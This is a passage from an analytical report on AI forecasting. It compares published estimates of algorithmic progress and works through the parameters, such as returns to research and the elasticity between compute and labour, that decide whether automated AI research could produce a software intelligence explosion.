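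Another year of normal progress is only weak evidence about whether scaling will break later. Suppose a forecaster thinks scaling is equally likely to last at least ten more years or to break at a random point within those ten. After one more year of normal progress, the probability that it lasts the full ten years rises only from 50% to 53%, because that year had a 90% chance of being normal even if scaling was going to break within the decade. After five normal years, the probability is still only 67%. Forecasters therefore have to base most of their probability of a break on arguments about data, cost and the limits of reinforcement learning.

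## The rate of algorithmic progress

Better training methods can keep AI improving even when developers can't afford much larger training runs. The date Cotra forecast was too late mainly because she assumed algorithmic progress of about 1.3x a year instead of 3x. But the 3x is also an estimate, and other published estimates range from about 1.6x to 60x. They differ because the evidence is thin and because researchers use one name for several quantities.

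### Two ways to measure it

The direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to find models released at different times that perform equally well and compare their training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, used a version of this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper draws lines through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of performance with the least compute, and finds that the compute required fell 16x to 60x a year.

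Few models are available to compare at any given level of performance, so a single pair can distort the estimated rate of progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would rise about 240-million-fold (5^12) in a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this case an obvious outlier, but less extreme flukes are harder to spot.

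The other way is to fit a formula to many models and credit better methods with whatever compute does not explain. Economists estimate productivity growth like this too, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out. In 2024, Epoch AI applied the method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It started from Hoffmann's scaling law, without the floor E, which its data could not pin down, and let models and datasets become more effective every year:

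L = A / (N × e^(n·t))^α + B / (D × e^(d·t))^β

Here *t* is the number of years since a base year, and *n* and *d* are the yearly rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by e^(n+d) each year. The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7x a year that is usually rounded to 3x. The 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3x to 1.8x a year. Epoch AI tried about 90 versions of the formula. The ten best together gave a similar median but a much wider interval, from 1.6x to 256x a year.

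### Compute and time rose together

Developers adopted better methods and larger training runs in the same years, so the data separate the two effects poorly. Suppose a capability score rises 0.55 units a year, as it does on the scale of Ho and colleagues, while training compute grows exactly 4.2x a year. Let *k* be the number of units the score gains when the natural logarithm of compute rises by one. Every row of this table then fits the data perfectly:

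| k | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from methods | Implied algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 58x a year |
| 0.168 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 6x a year |
| 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 3.7x a year |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 1.5x a year |

Real data contain a little more information, because some models use much more or less compute than is typical for their date. To learn from these models, Epoch AI's 2024 study had to assume that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. This assumption is clearly false and can bias the estimate in either direction. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

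Ho and colleagues dealt with the problem by measuring *k* separately. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share methods and data and differ mainly in compute. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, better methods accounted for 0.297 units a year, so algorithmic progress was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

However, each family has only four models, and the estimates differ widely between families. Llama 2 gives about 4x a year, the original Llama 5x and Llama 3.1 about 20x. With statistical error included, the range is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 figure less but found no strong reason to exclude it. Twelve models are too few to determine *k*, but this design is still better than the earlier one because it does not depend on chance differences between developers.

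### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI's figure of 16x to 60x a year describes catch-up progress, the fall in the cost of reaching a level that somebody has already reached. It is the right rate for predicting when a smaller company can reproduce an existing model. If chip prices don't change, then one year after a $100 million training run, matching it costs about $6 million at 16x a year, or $33 million at 3x.

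Advancing the frontier is harder than catching up, partly because a developer who is catching up can learn from the leader's models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold if you leave out the compute used to train the larger model. The developer of the world's strongest model has no better model to imitate. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded distilled models, but developers don't always disclose distillation or the use of text written by other models.

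MIRI's estimate also includes training after pretraining. By one estimate, the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. In a two-year window, a single tenfold gain multiplies the yearly rate by 3.2, enough to raise it from 5x to 16x, and such a gain might not happen again. Reasoning models also use more compute for every answer, which a comparison of training compute leaves out. Later models may do better partly because developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind.

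Ho and colleagues' central estimate also rose, from 6x to 9x, when they followed the models with the most efficient methods at each date instead of the most capable models.

Catch-up figures can also understate progress at the frontier. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, but argued that this figure could be much too low. Some abilities of later systems would have taken an astronomical amount of compute with 2012 methods, and a comparison at AlexNet's level misses that progress. The objection is sound, but it doesn't provide a usable number, because nobody can run the old methods at that scale.

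### Gains that depend on scale

If algorithmic efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier. The two designs are too similar for this to be plausible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained old and new designs to look for the unexplained gains.

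They compared LSTMs, the leading design for language models before 2017, with transformers, which replaced them. The models were all tiny, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. They first removed improvements from a transformer one at a time, and most gave a gain of less than 2x. The separate gains over an LSTM multiply to 21.7x, but the full set of improvements gave only 7.9x because the gains overlap.

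They then trained each design at several sizes. To reach a fairly high error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to 2023 training budgets gave these gains over 2012–2023:

- 352x from the switch to transformers
- 3.7x from Hoffmann's better balance between model size and data
- 2.6x from everything else they included.

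The total is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The two changes that help more at larger scale account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms.

A scaling law explains how one invention can produce gains for years. Suppose the old method has exponent α_old and the new one has α_new, with no floor. The factor by which the new method saves compute, for a model trained with compute C, is then

f(C) = constant × C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

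With exponents of 0.04 and 0.05, the saving grows as C^0.25. If compute grows 4.2x a year, the measured saving grows 1.43x a year, or 36-fold in ten years, even if nothing further is invented.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version, in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Doubling A leaves capability at 100, while doubling T raises it to 400. A researcher who expects capability to rise in proportion to compute will credit one doubling to compute and the other to better methods, although the methods haven't changed.

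The measured rate also depends on which older method the researcher uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all have the same improvement. Their efficiency appears to rise 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but there is no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because the improved models are always twice as efficient.

Algorithmic progress looks much slower for a developer who never increases their compute. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that at 10^16 FLOP the gain over about ten years may have been only 20x, or 1.35x a year. That is close to the rate Cotra assumed, although her forecast required the rate for the largest training runs.

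The result extrapolates from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 FLOP to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap. If the difference between the exponents changes by 25%, the two main changes still account for most of the gain, but the total gain is different. The experiments are good evidence that some gains grow with scale, but weak evidence for any particular estimate of the gain at the frontier.

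### Better data

Algorithmic progress, as researchers measure it, includes better training data, because good text lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI's 2024 formula doesn't distinguish between models learning more from their data and models having better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data contributed more. He describes 2022–2024 mostly as a period of larger models and datasets, though he thinks new designs and training methods have recently begun to matter more. He also counts the success of reinforcement learning partly as a data breakthrough, because it needed base models that could solve some problems before that training began.

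Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose a public model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using different combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP. At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one was equivalent to a 12x increase in compute, and replacing the recipe was equivalent to a 3.7x increase. Replacing both gave a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. This is well short of the 44x that would result from multiplying the separate gains, so gains overlap here too.

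The split between data and recipes may differ for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from careful filtering, while a large one can learn from more of the mediocre text. Many recipe improvements also mainly keep very large training runs stable, which helps little in a small run. The test used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, so results could differ for coding or mathematics.

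Data could still explain some progress that scale can't. Epoch AI's overview notes that models improved over the previous year although training compute grew little, and considers better data the more likely explanation. If so, forecasts need to account for where the data comes from, because developers can improve data only to a limited extent by filtering the existing web, while the supply of checked synthetic data and new training tasks might keep growing.

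### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | Design | Data | Rate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024) | Scaling law with yearly efficiency gains | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8–6.3x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (December 2025) | Effect of compute taken from three model families | Combined benchmark scores of leading models | 6x | 1–50x |
| MIRI (December 2025) | Lines through the most efficient models | Models from 2023–2025, including later training stages | 16–60x | 2–200x (80%), around an overall guess of 20x |
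| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Retraining old and new designs | Tiny models, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1x | None given |
| Patel and Han (2026) | Combining recipes and datasets of different years | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 1.49–1.65x (one standard deviation) |

Patel and Han's interval is the narrowest, but it covers only noise in the training runs, not uncertainty about whether results from small models hold at the frontier. Their estimate should therefore not get more weight than the others.

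Several other figures cluster near 3x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, lists Epoch AI's halving time alongside a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3x from the prices of openly available models. The price estimate measures the cost of running models rather than training them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

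*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) averages that price estimate with three others and gets about 2.5x a year, with a 95% range of 1.5x to 7.5x. One of the three, from an earlier version of Gundlach's work, is only 1.09x and counts only the gains that are the same at every scale. Counting only those gains seems too strict even for a world with constant compute, since switching to transformers saved about 77x at 2017 budgets. The final range also excludes 1.09x, although that estimate has a sixth of the weight.

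Anson Ho, the first author of both the 3x and the 6x studies, now guesses about 10x a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. For pretraining at the frontier, 3x a year still seems a reasonable central value, with a range of perhaps 1.5x to 10x. A forecast that also counts reasoning and other later training needs a higher central value.

### From a rate to a date

Over five years, 3x a year multiplies efficiency by 243 and 6x a year multiplies it by 7,776, which is 32 times as much. How far this moves a forecast depends on what happens to compute. Suppose a capability needs a million times today's effective compute:

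| Growth in training compute | Years at 3x | Years at 6x | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2x a year | 5.5 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.4x a year | 9.6 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| None | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress shortens the timeline by little more than a year when compute is growing quickly, but by about three years if spending levels off and compute grows only through better chips.

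The table keeps the requirement fixed, which is not always right. A forecaster might instead expect the capability to arrive when the score of Ho and colleagues has risen by two units. If past trends continue, this takes 3.6 years for any value of *k*, because every value fits the same past data. If compute stops growing, it takes about five years when *k* is 0.10, almost eight when it is 0.20, and 17 when it is 0.30. The division between compute and methods therefore matters most in forecasts of a slowdown, where past data are least informative because compute and methods were both growing.

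Borrowing a rate from another field is also risky, because it may not carry over. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* starts from image classifiers, whose efficiency grew 2.5x a year (80% interval about 1.75x to 6x), then applies a multiplier for the possibility that progress towards transformative AI is faster or slower. The multiplier makes the uncertainty explicit, but its value has to come from judgement.

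### When a constant rate stops making sense

Nobody has observed algorithmic progress with a constant research effort. According to figures that Tadepalli cites, OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3x a year since late 2022. A forecast that extends algorithmic progress of 3x a year assumes, usually implicitly, that research effort will keep growing at something like this rate. If growth in research effort halved on a logarithmic scale, and algorithmic progress eventually slowed in proportion, the rate of progress would fall from 3x to 1.7x a year. The gain over five years would then be 16x instead of 243x. The actual slowdown would depend on the returns to research, which may not be this simple.

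Researchers also need compute for experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A method can also look bad at small scale but work in a large run, and a laboratory with only enough compute for small experiments may discard it. A shortage of compute can therefore slow the discovery of better methods as well as reduce what developers gain from existing ones.

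*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that developers found so many methods that work best at large scale because they were planning larger runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that help at a fixed scale, and progress might slow less than Gundlach's results suggest. The historical data can't show how well such a search would work, because compute kept growing throughout.

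AI assistance could raise the rate instead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has noted that automated researchers could test many improvements to training data simply by training models on different versions and comparing the results. This work would speed up early if AI took over routine experiments, though each test would still use compute. Estimates of the rate based on data from 2012–2023 include almost none of this effect, but an estimate based on 2026 data would include an unknown amount.

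## The parameters that decide whether AI research accelerates itself

As AI does more of the research on algorithms, progress could keep accelerating without new chips, or it could speed up once and then slow down as improvements get harder to find. Most models of a software intelligence explosion start from economists' standard equation for the growth of ideas.

### The growth equation

Let A be software efficiency, measured by how many AI researchers of a given quality a fixed stock of chips can run, and let R be research effort. A simple version of the equation, in the notation that Tadepalli uses, is

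growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because some of them pursue the same ideas. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. For example, developers can remove duplicate pages from their training data only once, and then they have to look for a less obvious improvement. *GATE* uses an equation of the same form.

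Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Forecasters usually write this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. An explosion requires r to be greater than one. When research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

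With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2. When software efficiency doubles, so does the number of AI researchers, which alone would make progress 1.52 times as fast. But ideas also become harder to find, which slows progress by a factor of 1.41, so progress ends up 7% faster. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8, and each doubling leaves progress 10% slower.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the condition with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. One AI researcher writes two papers, which double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Here r is about 0.63, and progress keeps slowing. If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Here r is about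 1.7, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop the growth earlier.

The next table applies the same reasoning to other values of r. It assumes that the first doubling takes one month, an illustrative figure from Eth and Davidson, and that researchers never duplicate each other's work.

| Returns to research | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten doublings (about 1,000x) |
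|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 months | 14 months | 54 months |
| 0.83 | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 21 months |
| 1 | 1 month | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.07 | 0.83 months | 0.66 months | 8.2 months |
| 1.2 | 0.63 months | 0.35 months | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 0.16 months | 0.02 months | 2.7 months |

Whether r is above or below one determines whether progress keeps accelerating in the long run, but it makes little difference to the first few doublings, so progress that eventually fizzles can still be very fast at first. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r were 0.9 and the first doubling took three days, software would double about 30 times in the first year, which they estimate is roughly five years' worth of progress at the present rate. A government worried about the first year of automated research therefore shouldn't be too reassured by an estimate of r slightly below one.

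### Estimates from past progress

No one has yet observed AI doing AI research entirely without people, so forecasters estimate r from the period when people did it. If research effort grows steadily, the growth equation implies that software eventually grows r times as fast on a logarithmic scale, so r can be estimated by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of software by that of research effort. For example, if software efficiency grows 2.7x a year and research staff grows 2.3x, r is log 2.7 / log 2.3, or about 1.2.

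Eth and Davidson did this for several fields of AI and concluded that software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ran simulations with a central value of 1.2. Tadepalli compares both papers with estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues, who used data on computer chess, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used language models and computer vision:

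| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of AI | | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Four rates, mostly for language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

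Most of the central values are above one, but most of the ranges extend both above and below it. The estimates also overlap in their evidence, since four of the six use at least some computer vision data. Computer chess and image classification are convenient to study because researchers have measured progress in them for years, but neither resembles the research that AI would have to automate.

Eth and Davidson argue that estimates based on efficiency are too low because they leave out new abilities. They count a new ability as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. They guess, very roughly, that including new abilities would raise software progress from two doublings a year to four. That would double any r calculated from efficiency alone and raise every central value in the table to more than one. They admit that this unit is hard to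 apply before AI can do all the research, so nobody can check the guess against past data.

Measuring research effort by counting people creates an error in the other direction. Laboratories also increased their computing power very quickly over the same years. If some of the progress came from running more and larger experiments, dividing by staff growth alone attributes it to the researchers, and the estimate of r is too high.

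### Experiments need compute

The most important objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers would run out of compute for experiments. A laboratory could have a million automated researchers but too little compute to test most of their good ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour. This is the percentage by which a laboratory minimising its costs would reduce its ratio of compute to labour if compute became 1% more expensive relative to labour. At zero, the laboratory needs the two in fixed proportions. The higher the elasticity, the more easily extra labour can make up for missing compute.

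If K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and the two have equal weight, the usual formula for research effort is

R = [0.5 × K^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.5 × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity. Starting with K and L both equal to one, the table keeps compute fixed and multiplies labour by 1,000:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
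|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 2x | 2x |
| 0.8 | 8.3x | 16x |
| 1 | 32x | None |
| 2.58 | 330x | None |

Whenever the elasticity is below one, extra labour eventually stops helping, however good the AI researchers' returns would otherwise have been.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity using two measures of compute and got opposite results. According to Tadepalli, they found an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted all of a laboratory's research compute, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they counted experiments at the scale of the leading models instead. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense here, so the second result most naturally suggests a true value close to zero. Both estimates are several standard errors away from one, so random noise can't easily explain the disagreement, which comes from the choice of measure.

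Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments at the scale of today's best models. Its compute then doubles, but the best models now take eight times as much compute to train. The laboratory has twice as much compute as before by the first measure but a quarter as much by the second, because it can run only 25 experiments at the new leading scale. If its researchers kept up their rate of progress, they did so with more resources by the first measure and with fewer by the second.

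Which measure is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Some methods look good in small runs and fail in large ones, which supports counting only large experiments. But researchers also learn a good deal from runs far below the leading scale, or they would not use so much compute for them. The right measure probably lies between the two, so the elasticity could be anywhere from well below one to well above it.

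Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a training method becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run the same experiment with half the compute, so a fixed stock of chips supports more experiments every year. This argument holds if researchers only need to repeat experiments at a given level of capability, but not if each new idea needs a test that uses a fixed share of all the laboratory's chips.

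Ho and Whitfill measure research input by giving compute a weight of about two thirds and staff a weight of one third. With compute spending growing 3.7x a year and staff 2.3x, the combined input grows about 3.2x a year. If software efficiency grows 2.5x a year, as Tadepalli assumes, r is 0.80. In an automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, r stays at 0.80 if the compute needed for each experiment falls as fast as the compute needed to run each AI researcher. If experiments keep needing the same amount of compute, only the staff input, with its one-third weight, can grow, and r falls to about 0.27.

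Both values are below one, but neither is firm. The fixed weights assume an elasticity of exactly one, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Including new abilities, as Eth and Davidson recommend, could also bring the higher value back above one. Raising the lower value above one would be much harder, since the returns would have to be almost four times as large.

### Why faster AI and more capable AI are both needed

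The condition that r exceeds one assumes that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper describes the earlier period, when people still do some of it. The simple equation also treats research effort as a single number, which implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students can replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for research as a whole and drops the assumption.

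The paper therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research output a unit of compute provides on those tasks. Writing better code at the same cost counts as an efficiency gain, because AI could already write code. People do the remaining tasks, and extra work on one task only partly makes up for a shortage on another. The paper takes the elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, from *GATE*.

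Each kind of progress fails without the other. Suppose that AI can do half of the tasks and costs almost nothing to run. People remain the bottleneck on the other half, and with an elasticity of 0.61, research output can't exceed

(1 / 0.5)^(1 / (1 − 0.61)) = 5.9

times what the people could produce alone. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. To keep accelerating, a laboratory has to keep reducing the share of work that only people can do.

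If AI can do nearly every task, but the laboratory's chips can run only enough AI researchers to equal nine times its human staff, total research output can't exceed ten times what the people could produce alone. Teaching AI to do more tasks spreads the same AI labour more thinly, and that labour doesn't grow unless efficiency improves.

An explosion therefore requires two kinds of returns to exceed one. When cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether growth speeds up. If AI did all the tasks, only the efficiency condition would remain, and it matches the condition on r in the simple equation.

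To estimate efficiency returns, Tadepalli divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff. Both are natural logarithms of yearly growth factors:

efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Capability is harder, because nobody has a full list of research tasks and a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon as a substitute. If AI can do every task up to a certain length, and researchers' hours are spread over tasks of known lengths, a longer horizon translates into a larger share of automated work:

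capability returns = (horizon growth × software share × k) / ((1 − σ) × research growth)

The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 per year. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to more training compute, which would not be available in an explosion with fixed hardware. The parameter k describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. Its central value is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still required people. With an elasticity σ of 0.61 and research growth of 0.86, capability returns are 3.45.

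The estimate of k is weak. It comes from METR tasks that skilled people completed under timed conditions, and only 15 of those tasks took longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while some research projects take months. If Tadepalli had fitted k to all tasks longer than one hour, it would have been 0.52 and capability returns would have been about 1.4, which is still above one but no longer by a wide margin.

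Tadepalli then drew all the inputs from ranges 200,000 times:

| | Central estimate | Median of the draws | 95% interval | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The median for capability is well below the central estimate, mainly because the ranges for k and the elasticity extend much further down than up. Both conditions hold in 49% of the draws, producing an explosion. Only capability improves fast enough in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

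Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. Tadepalli is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, since efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, the other five inputs together account for 24%, and combinations of inputs account for the rest. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

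The paper suggests that a government that wants to prevent an explosion should slow efficiency rather than capability. At the central estimate, reducing efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough, but at the top of the 95% interval the reduction would have to be 60%. A government would therefore need to know the true rate to tell whether its policy was strong enough.

The paper's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for training new systems or running experiments. The 49% therefore doesn't account for the possibility that experiments become a bottleneck, which would make an explosion less likely. Tadepalli acknowledges this and describes the paper as a theory of what AI labour can contribute. The model also leaves out AI becoming far better than the best people at choosing what to work on, except as a gain in efficiency on that task. In the AI Futures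 Model, improvements of this kind are a main driver of fast progress, so including them would probably make an explosion more likely.

### Averaging four rates

The central estimate of efficiency returns is so close to one that small choices in the calculation can move it across the threshold. Tadepalli's figure of 0.92 for efficiency growth combines four estimates. The decline in the cost of running models gives 1.17 and has half the weight. The other three have a sixth each: 0.99 from language model training, 0.92 from image classification, and 0.09 from an estimate that counts only gains that are the same size at every scale of training.

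The weighted arithmetic mean is

(1.17 × 1/2) + (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09) × 1/6 = 0.92

The weighted geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the four rates, is about 0.71. Dividing each mean by research growth of 0.86 gives returns of 1.07 with the arithmetic mean and 0.83 with the geometric mean. With the same evidence and weights, the arithmetic mean therefore implies an explosion and the geometric mean implies a fizzle.

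If Tadepalli had centred the simulation on 0.71 and kept the same spread, efficiency returns would have exceeded one in about a third of the draws instead of 56%. An explosion requires both conditions, so it could have occurred in no more than that third.

The paper defends its use of the arithmetic mean by noting that averaging in logarithms gives more weight to estimates with narrow error ranges, and that one of the four estimates has no published error range. This is true of one way to combine whole probability distributions, but a plain weighted geometric mean ignores error ranges, so the arithmetic mean needs a different defence. One option is to have each simulation draw from only one of the four sources, chosen at random using the paper's weights. By a rough calculation, about 57% of draws then have efficiency returns above one, almost the same share as in the paper. This method also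 seems better because the four sources measure different things, and at most one of them can be measuring the right quantity.

The lowest rate causes nearly all of the disagreement. Without it, the arithmetic and geometric means are both about 1.08, and efficiency returns are roughly 1.26. The excluded rate is probably too low because it leaves out gains that depend on scale.

The choice of which researchers to count matters even more than the average:

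| Growth in efficiency | Growth in research effort | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 (arithmetic mean) | 0.86 (staff at leading laboratories) | 1.07 |
| 0.71 (geometric mean) | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 1.08 (without the lowest rate) | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| 0.92 | 1.15 (staff and experiment compute) | 0.80 |
| 0.92 | 0.21 (research and engineering staff across the sector) | 4.4 |

The paper mentions that staff across the sector has grown by only about 23% a year (the 0.21 in the last row), but its range for research growth, 0.64 to 1.15, excludes this figure. The slower rate is defensible because laboratories also benefit from ideas that people elsewhere publish, and so is the faster one, because the leading laboratories now do much of the work that matters and publish less of it. If the range included both, research growth would account for more than the 11% of the uncertainty the paper attributes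 to it, and efficiency progress might no longer dominate.

The growth rates also come from different periods. The staff figures start in late 2022, while the image classification data cover the decade before that, when research effort may have grown at a quite different pace. The data on falling running costs cover only April 2024 to November 2025. Measuring both rates at the same laboratories over the same years would be more useful than another method of averaging.

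### How fast and how far

Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research and on the elasticity that determines how far labour can replace experiments. These parameters have much less effect on the initial pace of progress, which depends on how much research the first fully automated laboratory can do.

Eth and Davidson point out that training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. In 2025, a developer with enough chips to train a leading model could probably have used them afterwards to run hundreds of thousands of copies. They expected that number to rise to many millions within a few years. But the first systems able to do all the AI research might need to reason for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

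Eth and Davidson guess that full automation would shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two, a speed-up of three to six times. A sixfold speed-up takes six times the research effort if researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), and 36 times if λ is 0.5. Duplication also makes an explosion more gradual. At r = 1.2 and with a first doubling of one month, ten doublings take 6.3 months if λ is 1, and 7.8 months if it is 0.5. Eth and Davidson expect less duplication among AI researchers than among people, because copies of one system can share what they know more easily.

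Training time also limits the speed. If a training run always takes three months, a laboratory can produce at most four generations of models a year, however good its AI researchers are. Improvements that need no new training run, such as better prompts and tools or more efficient code for running a model, would still take effect immediately. Other improvements would accumulate until the next run, so each generation might be a very large step.

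A laboratory could also use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Suppose efficiency doubles between one run and the next, and the laboratory uses half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to save time. If the first run takes 3 months, the next ones take 2.1, 1.5, 1.1 and so on, and all the runs together take only about ten months. Training time would then delay an explosion but not stop it. However, each new model would improve less than if the runs had stayed at full length.

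How far an explosion goes depends on the ceiling, meaning how much more efficient software can become before it reaches a fundamental limit. *GATE* allows ceilings from 50 times the present level to 100 million times. The table shows how long it would take to reach them if the first doubling took one month and returns stayed constant until the end:

| Returns to research | Time to a 50-fold gain | Time to a 100-million-fold gain |
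|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 8 months | 23 years |
| 1.2 | 4.4 months | 8.7 months |

If returns are 1.2, the ceiling hardly affects when the explosion ends, but it almost entirely determines how powerful the resulting AI is. If returns are 0.83, progress would probably slow long before it reached a high ceiling, so the ceiling matters less. Eth and Davidson note that returns would probably fall as software approached its limits, which would make the last part of an explosion slower than in the table.

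There is even less evidence about the ceiling on efficiency than about returns. For their simulations, Davidson and Houlden relied on interviews in which people guessed how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain. In a comment under *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one author calls these estimates especially speculative and accepts a critic's point that the range should be much wider than in the simulations, which would make extremely large explosions more likely. A wider range would not change how often an explosion begins in such a model, because that depends on the returns.

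## Measured speed-ups of AI research

Forecasters estimate the returns to research mostly from years when people did nearly all the work. By 2026, AI systems were doing enough of the work at the leading companies that researchers could look directly for a change in the pace of progress. Published figures for the speed-up range from 1.04x to 12x, largely because they measure different things.

### Four measures

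The speed-up of coding is how many times faster programmers finish code with AI than without it. The speed-up of research labour covers everything researchers do, including meetings and thinking, so a value of 4x means AI helps a company as much as having its whole staff work four times as fast. Forecasters use "uplift" for either of these. The speed-up of overall progress is how many times faster a company's models improve than in some earlier period. The share of work that AI leads is a separate measure, given as a percentage.

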